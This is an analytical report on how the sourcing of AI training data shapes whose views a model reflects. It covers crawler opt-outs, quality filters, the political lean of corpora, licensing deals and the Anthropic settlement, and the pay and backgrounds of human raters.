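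Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested the effect of honoring such late refusals. They took FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rates as educational, and removed every document whose site barred AI crawlers in January 2025. The corpus lost 8 percent of its tokens. Because larger publishers had left, the shares of news articles and of science and technology fell and the share of personal blogs rose, which would give individual bloggers slightly more weight in the data.

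Much of the text from sites that opted out remained in the data because other sites had republished it. The share of documents with a long passage in common with *The New York Times* fell only from 0.354 to 0.267 percent. Fan and colleagues also trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on both versions of the data. The average score on general knowledge tests was 42.5 with the opted-out text and 42.8 without it. A developer who looked only at those scores would conclude that honoring opt-outs doesn't hurt performance, and would miss any change in the model's opinions, which the tests don't measure.

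### Which news sites stay open

Refusals to be crawled could affect models' values most through the news. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared reputable and misinformation sites listed by Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates outlets for accuracy and political lean. Among sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites had been 23 percent in September 2023. The rates for any single crawler are lower. About 53 percent of reputable sites and 5 percent of misinformation sites barred GPTBot.

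A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The sample contains 3,179 reputable and 493 misinformation sites with valid files, so misinformation sites make up 13 percent of it. If 50 percent of the reputable sites and 5 percent of the others bar a crawler that obeys, about 1,590 reputable and 468 misinformation sites stay open to it:

**468 / (1,590 + 468) ≈ 0.23**

The misinformation share rises from 13 to 23 percent even though none of those sites publishes more. The 13 percent depends on which outlets Media Bias/Fact Check chose to rate, but the ratio of misinformation to reputable sites is multiplied by 0.95/0.50, or 1.9, whatever the starting share.

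This counts sites rather than words, and a national newspaper may publish more in a day than a conspiracy site does in a month. Later filtering may also remove some of the misinformation. A developer can pay for access to sites that block everyone else, as OpenAI has for several newspapers, and a crawler that ignores robots.txt collects the same pages as before.

Some servers block crawlers by name, regardless of what their robots.txt files permit. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested pages as Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 25.6 percent of misinformation sites blocked the request, about the same as the 24.8 percent of reputable sites. Under an older Anthropic name, the figures were 10.2 and 18.0 percent. Misinformation sites are therefore less open than their robots.txt files suggest, and the real shift is probably smaller than the calculated one.

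Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the text in the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb. The share of tokens from outlets rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46 to 0.26 percent, while the share from "hyperpartisan" domains rose from 27.7 to 31.0 percent. They don't claim that refusals caused either change. They call a domain "hyperpartisan" if its links on Twitter came mostly from registered Democrats or mostly from registered Republicans, so the label describes a site's audience. The word pairs most typical of the left-leaning group included "student" with "Yale" and "grants" with "NIH" (the US National Institutes of Health), so the group probably includes universities and research news, and more text from such sites would not mean more propaganda.

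### What quality filters keep

Filtering removes far more text than opt-outs do. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), FineWeb's developers dropped addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, kept pages that a classifier scored as English, and discarded pages with too much repetition, too many short lines or too few lines ending in punctuation. This left about 15 trillion tokens. To make FineWeb-Edu, they had a Llama model rate sample pages for educational value, trained a classifier on the ratings, and kept only pages that scored 3 or more out of 5. That left 1.3 trillion tokens, less than 9 percent of FineWeb.

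DCLM, another widely used filter, uses a different standard of quality. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), its developers trained a classifier to tell random web pages from good examples, which were machine-generated instructions with answers and the top-voted answers in Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The forum members' votes therefore help determine which web pages a model learns from.

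Gururangan and colleagues were the first to show that this type of filter favors text from wealthier and more educated places. They rebuilt OpenAI's GPT-3 filter, which was trained to give higher scores to pages resembling books, Wikipedia and the links popular on Reddit. They then scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, because a school's location shows what kind of community its writers come from. With other factors held constant, articles from areas with twice the home values scored about 1 point higher out of 100, and articles from wholly rural counties scored about 7 points lower than those from wholly urban ones. Articles from larger schools and better-educated areas also scored higher.

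These effects were modest, together explaining only 14 percent of the variation between schools. Subject matter had a larger effect, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the election scoring 35 points higher than pieces about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered scores by 5 points. If the pattern holds outside school newspapers, the teacher's post about immigration would score higher as an essay on national politics than as an account of her own pupils. The filter did not favor accuracy, since news from reliable and unreliable outlets received the same scores.

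Filters newer than GPT-3's also favor some writers. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 filters on African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Thirteen were more likely to discard it than the English associated with white Americans. In the FineWeb dataset, a classifier identified 0.03 percent of documents as African American Language. In FineWeb-Edu, which was filtered from the same pages, the share was about 33 times smaller, at 0.0009 percent.

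Those shares are rough estimates. When native speakers checked a sample of documents the classifier had picked from C4, an older filtered corpus, they found features of African American Language in fewer than half. They thought 51 percent of the texts with such features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the style on social media. A model trained on this text learns partly from imitations of Black Americans' speech.

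Filters can also remove text about a group, whoever wrote it. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) ran four filters on English sentences from Common Crawl and compared groups among the sentences that at least one filter flagged. A blocklist of sexual words accounted for 76.8 percent of the flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people, against 48.5 percent of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. The figures were 61.4 percent for women and 47.3 percent for men. A list of slurs accounted for a smaller share of the flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people (3.5 percent) than of those that mentioned people who are not (5.7 percent).

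The comparison covers only flagged sentences, so it doesn't measure what share of all text about transgender people a filter removes. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged. Two readers are too few to settle what a corpus should contain, but their answers suggest that the filters remove a lot of harmless text.

*AboutMe* (2024), which used site owners' descriptions of themselves, also found that filters differ in whose pages they keep, depending on their design and on the texts chosen as examples of quality. A developer therefore can't assume that a new filter will keep the same people's pages as an old one. To check, the developer can collect writing by members of its target population, run the new filter on it, and compare the pass rate with that of other text.

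### How the mix is chosen

The developer then decides how much of each filtered source to use, usually by training small models on different mixtures and comparing their test scores. In a typical case, described in *SmolLM2* (2025), models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on exam-style questions and those trained on DCLM did better on tests of common sense, so the developers tried several ratios and settled on 60 percent FineWeb-Edu and 40 percent DCLM.

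Developers can choose the ratio without considering who wrote the text, but it still affects how much of each group's writing ends up in the training data. Deas and colleagues estimate that African American Language makes up 0.0009 percent of FineWeb-Edu and 0.01 percent of DCLM. If documents in the two sets are equally long, the 60/40 mix contains about 0.005 percent, which is five times the share in FineWeb-Edu alone but a sixth of the share in unfiltered FineWeb. A developer could compare these shares along with its other results when choosing a ratio.

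### The political lean of finished corpora

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) estimated the political lean that remains after all these steps. They had two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, label between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each of six open training sets as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training set | Use | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
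|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Example answers for OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | Preference data for OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

All six datasets contain more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. The two used after pretraining have less political content, but the imbalance is greater. Since example answers usually shift a model's positions most, their ratio of 6.28 left-leaning documents to each right-leaning one may matter more than the larger volume of political text in pretraining.

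The labels contain errors. On 2,923 American news articles that people had already rated, the two models together missed 41 percent of the left-leaning articles and 25 percent of the right-leaning ones. On 145 political documents taken from Dolma, they missed 19 and 11 percent. Ceron and colleagues point out that both tests suggest the true ratios are higher than the table shows.

Mistakes on neutral documents could distort the ratios in either direction. In the news test, 14 percent of neutral articles received a political label. The rate must be much lower for ordinary web pages, because only 6 percent of Dolma 3 received one. But neutral documents are so numerous that even a small error rate matters. If 1 percent were wrongly labelled as left-leaning, these errors would make up about a quarter of Dolma 3's left-leaning total. The Dolma test can't rule this out, because it included no neutral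 documents.

Ceron and colleagues also checked the documents' political lean by the news outlets they came from. Among documents from outlets with a known lean, 80 to 86 percent came from left-leaning ones. However, 74 of the 94 outlets on their list (79 percent) lean left, so a crawl that took equally from each outlet would give nearly the same result. The check is better evidence about America's most visited news sites than about how developers build corpora.

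Obeying news outlets' refusals to be scraped would reduce the left-leaning share of political text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 19.6 percent of left-leaning outlets barred GPTBot, compared with 4.1 percent of right-leaning outlets and 58 percent of neutral ones. If the same rates applied to all political text, obeying the refusals would reduce a left-to-right ratio of 1.77 to about 1.5.

### Why the correlation with models does not prove cause

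Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models trained on it. For each of eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and policing, they subtracted the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones and divided the result by their total. They measured the models' stances with 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party, giving each model 72 versions of each statement, 30 times each. The average correlation between data and model was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect linear match. It ranged from 0.66 for Pythia, a correlation not statistically distinguishable from zero, to 0.96 for OLMo 3 after fine-tuning.

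This result is consistent with models taking their politics from their training data, but it could also arise in other ways. The comparison covers only eight issues, so the estimates are imprecise. For Falcon 2, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The pretraining corpora also have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so Falcon 2's stances would probably correlate strongly with The Pile too, even though Falcon 2 was not trained on it.

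The wording of the issues also raises the correlation. Four describe left-wing policies, such as expanded social welfare, and four describe right-wing ones, such as restrictive migration. A corpus and a model that both lean left will tend to support the left-wing policies and oppose the right-wing ones. If the corpus scored 0.5 on every left-wing policy and −0.5 on every right-wing one, and the model scored 0.2 and −0.2, the correlation would be 1, even though the model's stances were much weaker. The comparison would show only that both lean left. Rewording every issue so that support always meant the left-wing position would be a harder test, because a high correlation would then require the model to lean furthest left on the same issues as its data.

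Ceron and colleagues call the link associative. To establish cause, researchers would have to train two base models on corpora that differ only in, for example, their balance of documents about migration, and then compare the models' stances. Liu and colleagues ran this kind of test on small models by varying the balance of examples used after pretraining, and the models' answers followed that balance. The same test on pretraining data would cost much more, because each comparison requires training at least two base models from scratch.

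### Whether a large enough scrape represents everyone

Scraping more text reduces errors due to chance, but it doesn't correct for some people being more likely to enter the sample than others. If a group makes up 10 percent of a population and writes 1 percent of its web text, a scrape ten times as large will contain ten times as many of the group's documents, but they will still be 1 percent of the total. A base model's likelihoods depend on that share, so the common defense that a corpus of trillions of words must include everyone's views doesn't address the bias.

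Ceron and colleagues examined four pretraining sets, ranging from 180 gigabytes to 4 terabytes, and found that all four leaned left. RedPajama-v2, one of the largest corpora in Deas and colleagues' study, had the highest share of African American Language, but that was only 0.18 percent. Light filtering probably explains why its share was higher than the others.

A better version of the defense is that 0.18 percent of a corpus of 20.8 billion documents is still about 37 million documents, which may be enough for a model to learn how a group writes and what its members think, even if it seldom expresses those views unprompted. Later training could then get the model to express them. This is plausible, but it depends on the text being authentic, which much of the African American Language in C4 apparently is not. It also depends on the developer doing that later training, because asking the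 model for a group's views may not be enough. When Elle told reward models whose opinions to apply, their scores barely changed.

A developer could instead give underrepresented text more weight. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest adjusting the sampling to make up for sites that opt out. This works for groups of websites, whose opt-outs anyone can count, but it is much harder for groups of people when three-quarters of documents can't even be tied to a region. Heavy filtering also leaves little text to reweight. To raise African American Language from 0.0009 to 1 percent of FineWeb-Edu, a developer would have to repeat each document more than a thousand times, and the model would mostly memorize them. Relaxing the filter would instead add text from new authors.

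Changing the filters or reweighting the scraped text cannot add the views of people who publish nothing online. Buying access to blocked sites or adding out-of-copyright books brings in more published authors, but not these people. If they belong to the target population, the developer has to ask them for their views.

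## Licensing published works: who is paid and whose writing is added

Developers can pay the owners of much of the writing that crawlers miss for permission to train on it. Newspapers keep their archives behind paywalls, academic publishers sell journals by subscription, and most books in copyright never appear lawfully on the open web. Whether licensing this text changes a model's values depends on whose writing the contract covers and how the developer uses it.

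### What developers pay for

A training licence lets a developer copy a set of works into its training data, and the seller usually supplies a machine-readable copy. The contract may also let the developer show extracts to users, or limit how much of a work the model may reproduce. Because one developer's use of an archive doesn't stop another from using it, most sellers keep the right to license it again.

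Sellers of separate items tend to charge by the item, as with HarperCollins's price of $5,000 a title. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report prices of 2 to 4 cents for a stock image and $1 to $4 for a minute of video. News groups and academic publishers more often sell a whole archive, or continuing access to new material, for a flat fee. The table gives some of the larger text deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list.

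| Seller | Buyer | Reported price | Do the writers get a share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | Over $250 million for five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services | No |
| The New York Times | Amazon | $20–25 million a year | No |
| Dotdash Meredith (magazines) | OpenAI | At least $16 million a year | No |
| Wiley (science publishing) | Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Perplexity | $23 million | No |
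| Taylor & Francis (academic publishing) | Microsoft | About $10 million | Unclear |
| Le Monde | OpenAI and Perplexity | Undisclosed | 25 percent to journalists |

These prices come from announcements, company filings and the press because the contracts are private. They are probably a small and unusual sample. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), a tally by the newsletter writer Rob Kelly, lists 91 public deals since January 2023. Kelly, who is openly enthusiastic about licensing, repeats a former Meta dealmaker's guess that there are 50 to 100 private deals for every public one.

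### Who signs and who gets the money

News publishers account for 48 of the 91 deals Kelly found, music and other audio for 16, and images and video for 12. OpenAI has signed 24, almost twice as many as Microsoft or Meta. Kelly found no deal that Anthropic had announced, although Oderinwale and Kazlauskas name the company as a buyer of Wiley's content.

Large rights holders have an advantage because much of the cost of a deal doesn't depend on its size. A buyer has to check that the seller holds the rights and that the text is worth having, but the seller can't hand the text over for inspection because the buyer could copy it. Suppose the lawyers and checks for one contract cost $20,000. That would rule out a deal for a single $5,000 book, but would add only $20 a title for a publisher licensing 1,000 titles. A schoolteacher with a blog can't realistically enter this market on her own, and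 neither can most small newspapers unless they negotiate jointly.

When an intermediary signs, the people who wrote the text may get nothing. Only 7 of the 24 deals Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined paid creators, which they attribute to creators' weak bargaining power. They credit the journalists' union for the exception at Le Monde, where journalists get 25 percent, but the total is undisclosed, so the amount could be small or large. Both work at Open Data Labs, and their paper argues for organised data markets, so a finding that current arrangements leave creators out suits their case.

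Their table also supports a milder conclusion than their summary. They mark seven of the other entries as unclear, partial, variable or not applicable, and the list includes a company takeover and a legal settlement. Of the 16 remaining deals, which they mark yes or no, seven pay creators, but several of those are for music or video. Of the nine licences for written work, two pay the writers (HarperCollins's and Le Monde's), five do not, and two are unclear.

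### The Anthropic settlement

The best-known payment to authors came from a lawsuit rather than a licence. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate collections. It could have bought books, but wanted to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog". Three authors sued the company in 2024.

The case turned on fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the work's market. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup applied this test to each of Anthropic's uses separately:

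- Training Claude on the books was fair use. Alsup called it "exceedingly transformative", and the authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their work.
- Scanning print books that Anthropic had bought was also fair use, because each scan replaced a paper copy that the company then threw away.
- Keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use, even if Anthropic later trained on some of them.

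The company then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. A book qualified only if it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number and its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office within set time limits. The final list held 482,460 works. If the schoolteacher had self-published a memoir and never registered it, she would receive nothing, even if Anthropic had downloaded it.

Owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the works listed in the Anthropic settlement by April 2026, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) puts the payment at $3,127 per work after lawyers' fees and other costs. If a publisher still holds the rights to a trade book, it splits the payment evenly with the author by default. Bloomsbury, which has 14,087 titles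 on the list, could expect about $21 million.

The court gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026. Three law firms filed two appeals over fees, and a rights holder appealed over issues including the exclusion of unregistered books. Payments went ahead despite the appeals. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website announced a first instalment of about 70 percent for the week of November 23, and *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reported that authors had begun to receive $2,203.56 per work. The rest is due after Anthropic's last payment into the fund, which Writer Beware expects by September 2027.

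The settlement paid $3,000 per book to resolve authors' claims over past copying. It did not buy the right to train on their books, so the sum is not a market price for training. Authors kept any claims about Claude's answers and about anything Anthropic did from August 25, 2025 onwards. The court judged the sum against the legal damages for infringement, which start at $750 a work in ordinary cases, and nobody had to estimate what a book adds to a model. Authors had no say in whether Anthropic used their books, so the settlement changed who was paid but not whose writing Claude had learned from. They could take the money, object, or leave the settlement and sue for themselves.

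The fair use ruling may weaken the market for book licences. In spring 2024 a new Anthropic employee emailed major publishers about licensing but let the conversations lapse, and the company instead bought millions of print books, many of them second-hand. Alsup ruled that this was lawful, and authors earn nothing from the sale of used copies. The case settled before an appeals court could review the ruling, so other judges may still decide differently. If they follow it, a book licence mainly saves a developer the trouble of scanning and the risk of a lawsuit. Licences for paywalled archives and live feeds are worth more because developers can't buy that material second-hand.

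### Does copyright push developers towards skewed text?

Copyright can also affect a model through the works a developer leaves out. Levendowski (2018) gave the fullest version of this argument in *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem*. The paper predates ChatGPT, and some steps in its argument have held up better than others.

Levendowski observes that AI systems learn from very large numbers of human works, many of them in copyright, which is still true. Levendowski then argues that copying such works carries a legal risk that rich companies can avoid but newcomers can't. Facebook could train on what its own users posted, IBM could buy companies for their data, and Google could sign contracts with news agencies, but a start-up or a university could do none of these things.

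Levendowski argues that developers without such means turn to text that is easy to get and unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. The standard example was 1.6 million emails between employees of Enron, an energy company that collapsed after a huge fraud. A regulator had put the emails online, and nobody seemed likely to sue. Other safe choices were Wikipedia, whose authors allow reuse, and books whose copyright had expired, which in the United States then meant mostly books published before 1923.

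This prediction was only partly right about what developers would do. The largest ones mostly accepted the legal risk and copied the open web, including much recent copyrighted text. Authors accused Anthropic and other companies of taking their books. The prediction fits developers who promise to use nothing without permission, and it could fit others better now that Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

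The safe sources also underrepresent many people's views. Levendowski describes writers published before 1923 as wealthier, whiter and more Western than those published today. A model trained only on their books would learn "queer" as a word for strange or as an insult, but not that many people now use it of themselves with pride. The cutoff for old books now moves forward each year, but this changes little, since by 2026 it had reached only books published in 1930. In a 2011 survey, only 8.5 percent of Wikipedia's editors were women, though another estimate was about 16 percent.

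Levendowski concludes that courts should treat training as fair use, so that developers can add copyrighted works to dilute the skewed ones and fill particular gaps. In its response, *Bias Mitigation Using the Copyright Doctrine of Fair Use* (2017), the machine-learning research company Fast Forward Labs accepts the legal reasoning but doubts the benefit. The company sees no reason to expect less bias in a set of recent textbooks than in Wikipedia.

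Levendowski's opening example supports that doubt. Google trained word2vec, a tool that represents words based on the words that appear near them, on recent news articles of the kind it had licensed from agencies. Researchers found that the tool completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". The stereotype appeared even though the text was recent, written by professional journalists, and posed little legal risk to Google. Levendowski concedes that copyrighted works are not free of bias. The remaining argument is that they give developers a wider choice, though developers still have to choose well.

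Alsup's ruling granted much of what Levendowski wanted from the courts, but rich companies still have an advantage. Even if training is fair use, a newcomer needs lawful copies, and Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on its print books.

### Models built without permission problems

Several recent projects work within the limits that Levendowski described. The Common Pile, released in 2025, contains about eight terabytes of only openly licensed and public-domain text, including research papers, government documents, computer code, wikis and old books. Common Corpus, which has about two trillion tokens, relies heavily on books and newspapers whose copyright has expired. Apertus, a Swiss public model, was trained on text from the ordinary web, but its developers removed text from sites that now refuse AI crawlers, even text collected before the refusal.

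The first two collections support the claim that legally safe text comes from a narrow set of writers. Much of it is old, official or technical, so a developer who uses it gets writing by many civil servants, scientists and programmers but few living novelists or columnists. Fan and colleagues found that a corpus changes differently when developers honour opt-outs, losing news and gaining personal blogs.

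None of this shows that the resulting models hold different values. Showing that would require comparing each model with an otherwise identical one that was also trained on the missing text, and the projects have mainly tried to prove that their models are capable. The Common Pile's developers, for example, reported that a model trained on it performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size. Later training could also hide a difference, because training on example answers sets most of a model's positions on the topics those answers cover.

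### How much a licence can add

Licensed text is a small part of the training data for a model trained mostly on English. If a book averages 100,000 words, all 482,460 works in the Anthropic settlement come to about 48 billion words, less than half a percent of FineWeb. Developers may well give books extra weight by repeating them. Alsup noted that Anthropic came to value well-written books most highly for its training mixes.

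Licensed text can matter much more in a smaller language. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes a Norwegian corpus of 82 billion words, about a third of which (26 billion) came from books and newspapers under publishers' control. A Norwegian developer who gets permission to use that text gains a large body of local writing that the open web lacks.

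Licences can also bring back a few of the news sites that block crawlers, mainly those large enough to negotiate. In Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' sample, about 1,700 reputable news sites blocked OpenAI's crawler. One contract with a media group may cover many titles, but the 48 public news deals are spread across all developers and can't restore most of the sites they lost.

Buyers also choose which large outlets to add. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, surveyed licensing deals in *Bringing Law and Order to the AI Wild West*. It reports that Meta signed with CNN, USA Today and Le Monde's parent group, as well as Fox News, The Daily Caller and The Washington Examiner. A developer worried that its political text leans left could choose outlets to offset that. Whether the model's positions changed would depend on how the developer used the articles.

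### Paying for live access instead of training

Developers increasingly pay for live access to articles instead of training on them. When a user asks a question, the chatbot's software searches the publisher's current articles and places the relevant passages in the model's prompt. The model then uses them to write an answer, often with a link. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the articles stop influencing its answers when the contract ends. Meta's news deals work at least partly this way. Media and the Machine counted 2 deals for live access or attribution in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and projects 34 for 2026.

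Live access to licensed articles can change what a chatbot tells a user about yesterday's immigration bill, and an article's slant may carry over into the answer. It can't affect answers when the software retrieves nothing, as when a user asks how to talk to their mother. A developer measuring how far a model's answers are from those of its target population should therefore test with search on and with search off. If the gap closes only when search is on, the licensed articles are closing it, and the model's own leanings are unchanged.

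Some contracts cover both training and use in products. The New York Times lets Amazon train on its articles and also use them for summaries by Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. The reported price of such a deal doesn't show how much the buyer paid for each use.

### The comparison that is still missing

No published study appears to have measured the values of otherwise identical models trained with and without licensed text. The Norwegian project came closest. The country's publishers had complained to the government about developers using their works, and the culture ministry asked the National Library for evidence to base a compensation scheme on. With the publishers' consent, de la Rosa and colleagues trained two sets of models for the same number of steps, one with the publishers' books and newspapers and one without.

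Adding both books and newspapers tended to improve performance, while fiction seemed to reduce it. The main comparison is flawed because the larger corpus differs in more than copyright. About 16 billion of its 42 billion extra words came from other sources, since the team added foreign-language text to keep the languages in proportion. A follow-up experiment avoids much of this problem. The researchers took nine copies of the model trained without the publishers' text and trained each further on a different selection, such as newspapers, nonfiction, books first written in Norwegian, or translated books.

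The tests covered skills such as translation, summarising and general knowledge, and included one for bias against groups of people. None measured the models' positions on contested questions. But the nine copies are almost exactly what researchers would need to study values. They could ask each copy the same open questions about immigration or religion, and measure how far its answers are from those of a sample of Norwegians. If training on original Norwegian books brought the answers closer and training on translated books did not, that would be good evidence that licensing local authors' books changes whose values a model reflects. The team has not released the models trained on copyrighted text, so for now only its members could run this test.

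A fuller experiment would add two controls. The first would train a copy on the same amount of extra text from open sources, to separate the effect of licensed writing from that of more training. The second would test Levendowski's argument directly by training one copy on recent books and another on the same number of out-of-copyright books of the same kinds. The researchers would then fine-tune every copy on identical example answers and measure again. They would also need to repeat each run, because two models trained on the same text are never exactly alike. If recent and old books produced different positions before fine-tuning but not after it, a developer would do better to spend its licensing budget on example answers.

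## Hiring raters: who they are and how much their background matters

Developers usually buy new example answers and ratings by the hour through other companies. These companies recruit very different people, so a developer's choice of supplier largely determines whose judgments it gets. Crowd platforms such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk let people sign up and do short tasks at home. Outsourcing firms employ staff, often in countries with low wages, and assign them to a client's project. Firms such as Mercor and Surge AI recruit lawyers, doctors, engineers and other professionals as contractors.

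### What raters earn and who they are

Raters' pay ranges from under $2 to several hundred dollars an hour. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that Kenyan staff of the outsourcing firm Sama took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling violent and sexual text, which OpenAI used to build a filter. Academic researchers who hire through Prolific pay more. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) paid £9 an hour, and *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) paid $12.

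Some raters in rich countries also earn little. The Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for the union's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The workers reported medians of $15 an hour and 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year, and a quarter relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 percent received any pay for such time. The survey is small, and a union may hear most from workers with grievances.

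Professionals are offered much higher rates. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report, lists offers of up to $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. Rates vary almost as much by supplier as by profession. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, compares the rates that platforms advertised between November 7 and December 4, 2026. For work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the median was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners.

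| Work | Hourly pay | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling harmful text in Kenya for OpenAI, before 2023 | $1.32–2 | Take-home pay reported by *Time* |
| Research tasks on Prolific, 2023 | £9 or $12 | Rates paid by two academic teams |
| Data work in the US through contractors | $15 | Median in the Communications Workers of America survey |
| Mathematics and science, open to US residents | $90 | Median advertised rate, AITraining.jobs |
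| Testing models for unsafe behavior, open to US residents | $90 | Median advertised rate, AITraining.jobs |
| Law, medicine and finance, open to US residents | $24–300 | Lowest and highest platform medians, AITraining.jobs |
| Civil rights law | Up to $400 | Advertised rate, PYMNTS |

Advertised rates are a poor guide to income. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is an average of about $133 each, or an hour and a half of work at $90 an hour. Either most contractors work only part of the day or many earn much less than the advertised rates.

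Many raters take the work because they have lost a better job. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off corporate staff, underemployed writers, full-time workers taking a side job, and new graduates with advanced degrees who can't find work. A Verge article quoted in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* describes a former journalist who had moved into content marketing, where AI then took over much of the work. A recruiter offered her a copywriting job starting at $45 an hour, but it turned out to be training AI.

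Crowd platforms are changing too. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30 percent of participants on Prolific. A developer that recruited there a few years ago may therefore get a different mix of people today without asking for one.

### Whose judgment a professional supplies

Unlike earlier raters, professionals also write the standards for judging answers, in addition to comparing them. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes Mercor contractors who create rubrics, which are scoring guides that developers use to train and evaluate models. A rubric lists what a good answer should contain and how many points each item earns. A grading model can then apply the rubric to any number of answers, as it can with the principles in a constitution.

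Suppose a doctor writes a rubric for questions about whether an elderly patient should stop treatment. She gives a response three points for asking what the patient wants and one for asking what the family wants. Another doctor, trained where families usually make such decisions, might reverse the points. Both rubrics are medically sound, and a model trained on either will learn a position on who should decide.

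Hiring by credential makes sense for many questions. A tax lawyer will judge tax advice better than a random sample of adults. In Coyne's terms, the lawyer supplies evidence about the facts, which doesn't require a representative panel. But a law degree confers no special authority when the same lawyer rates answers about immigration or religion. On those questions, the developer gets the opinions of people with advanced degrees who have time for contract work. The recruiting firms advertise credentials and pay, but little is public about their contractors' ages, religion or politics, and strict non-disclosure agreements discourage the contractors from describing their work.

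Whether this narrowing matters depends on how far people's backgrounds shape their ratings, and on whether the difference survives training.

### How ratings differ between groups

PRISM, the dataset that supplied prompts for earlier experiments, was designed to record who gives feedback as well as what they say. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers from around the world through Prolific. The US and British samples, of about 300 people each, were matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Participants first described themselves and how they wanted a model to behave. Most then held six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening prompt, and participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

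The models' ranking changed with who was rating them and what they talked about. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, a small Llama model dropped seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Some of this variation is chance, because the ten leading models were nearly tied in random samples of 100 people from the whole pool. Some may also come from the topics, which participants chose. Identity predicted topic somewhat, with older people talking more about elections and travel, for example, but people of very different backgrounds often asked about the same things.

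Kirk and colleagues then simulated a developer that lets a small panel choose one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew panels from the American sample, took the model each panel had rated highest, and measured how much the rest of the population liked it. Panels of 10 tended to choose less popular models than panels of 100 did. Panels of 100 men tended to choose models that were less popular with the whole population than those chosen by mixed panels of the same size.

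The population as a whole did better under panels of 100 White people than under representative panels, but people who were not White did worse. This can happen because White people are the majority, so their gains can outweigh other people's losses in the average. A developer that reported only average satisfaction would have preferred the all-White panels.

Pei and Jurgens took a narrower approach and asked Americans to perform standard labelling tasks. Their dataset, POPQUORN, holds 45,000 judgments by 1,484 people matched to the US population on sex, age and race. In one task, 262 of them rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. Black raters scored the same comment about 0.29 points higher than White raters did, and people over 60 scored comments higher than middle-aged people did. Men and women didn't differ measurably.

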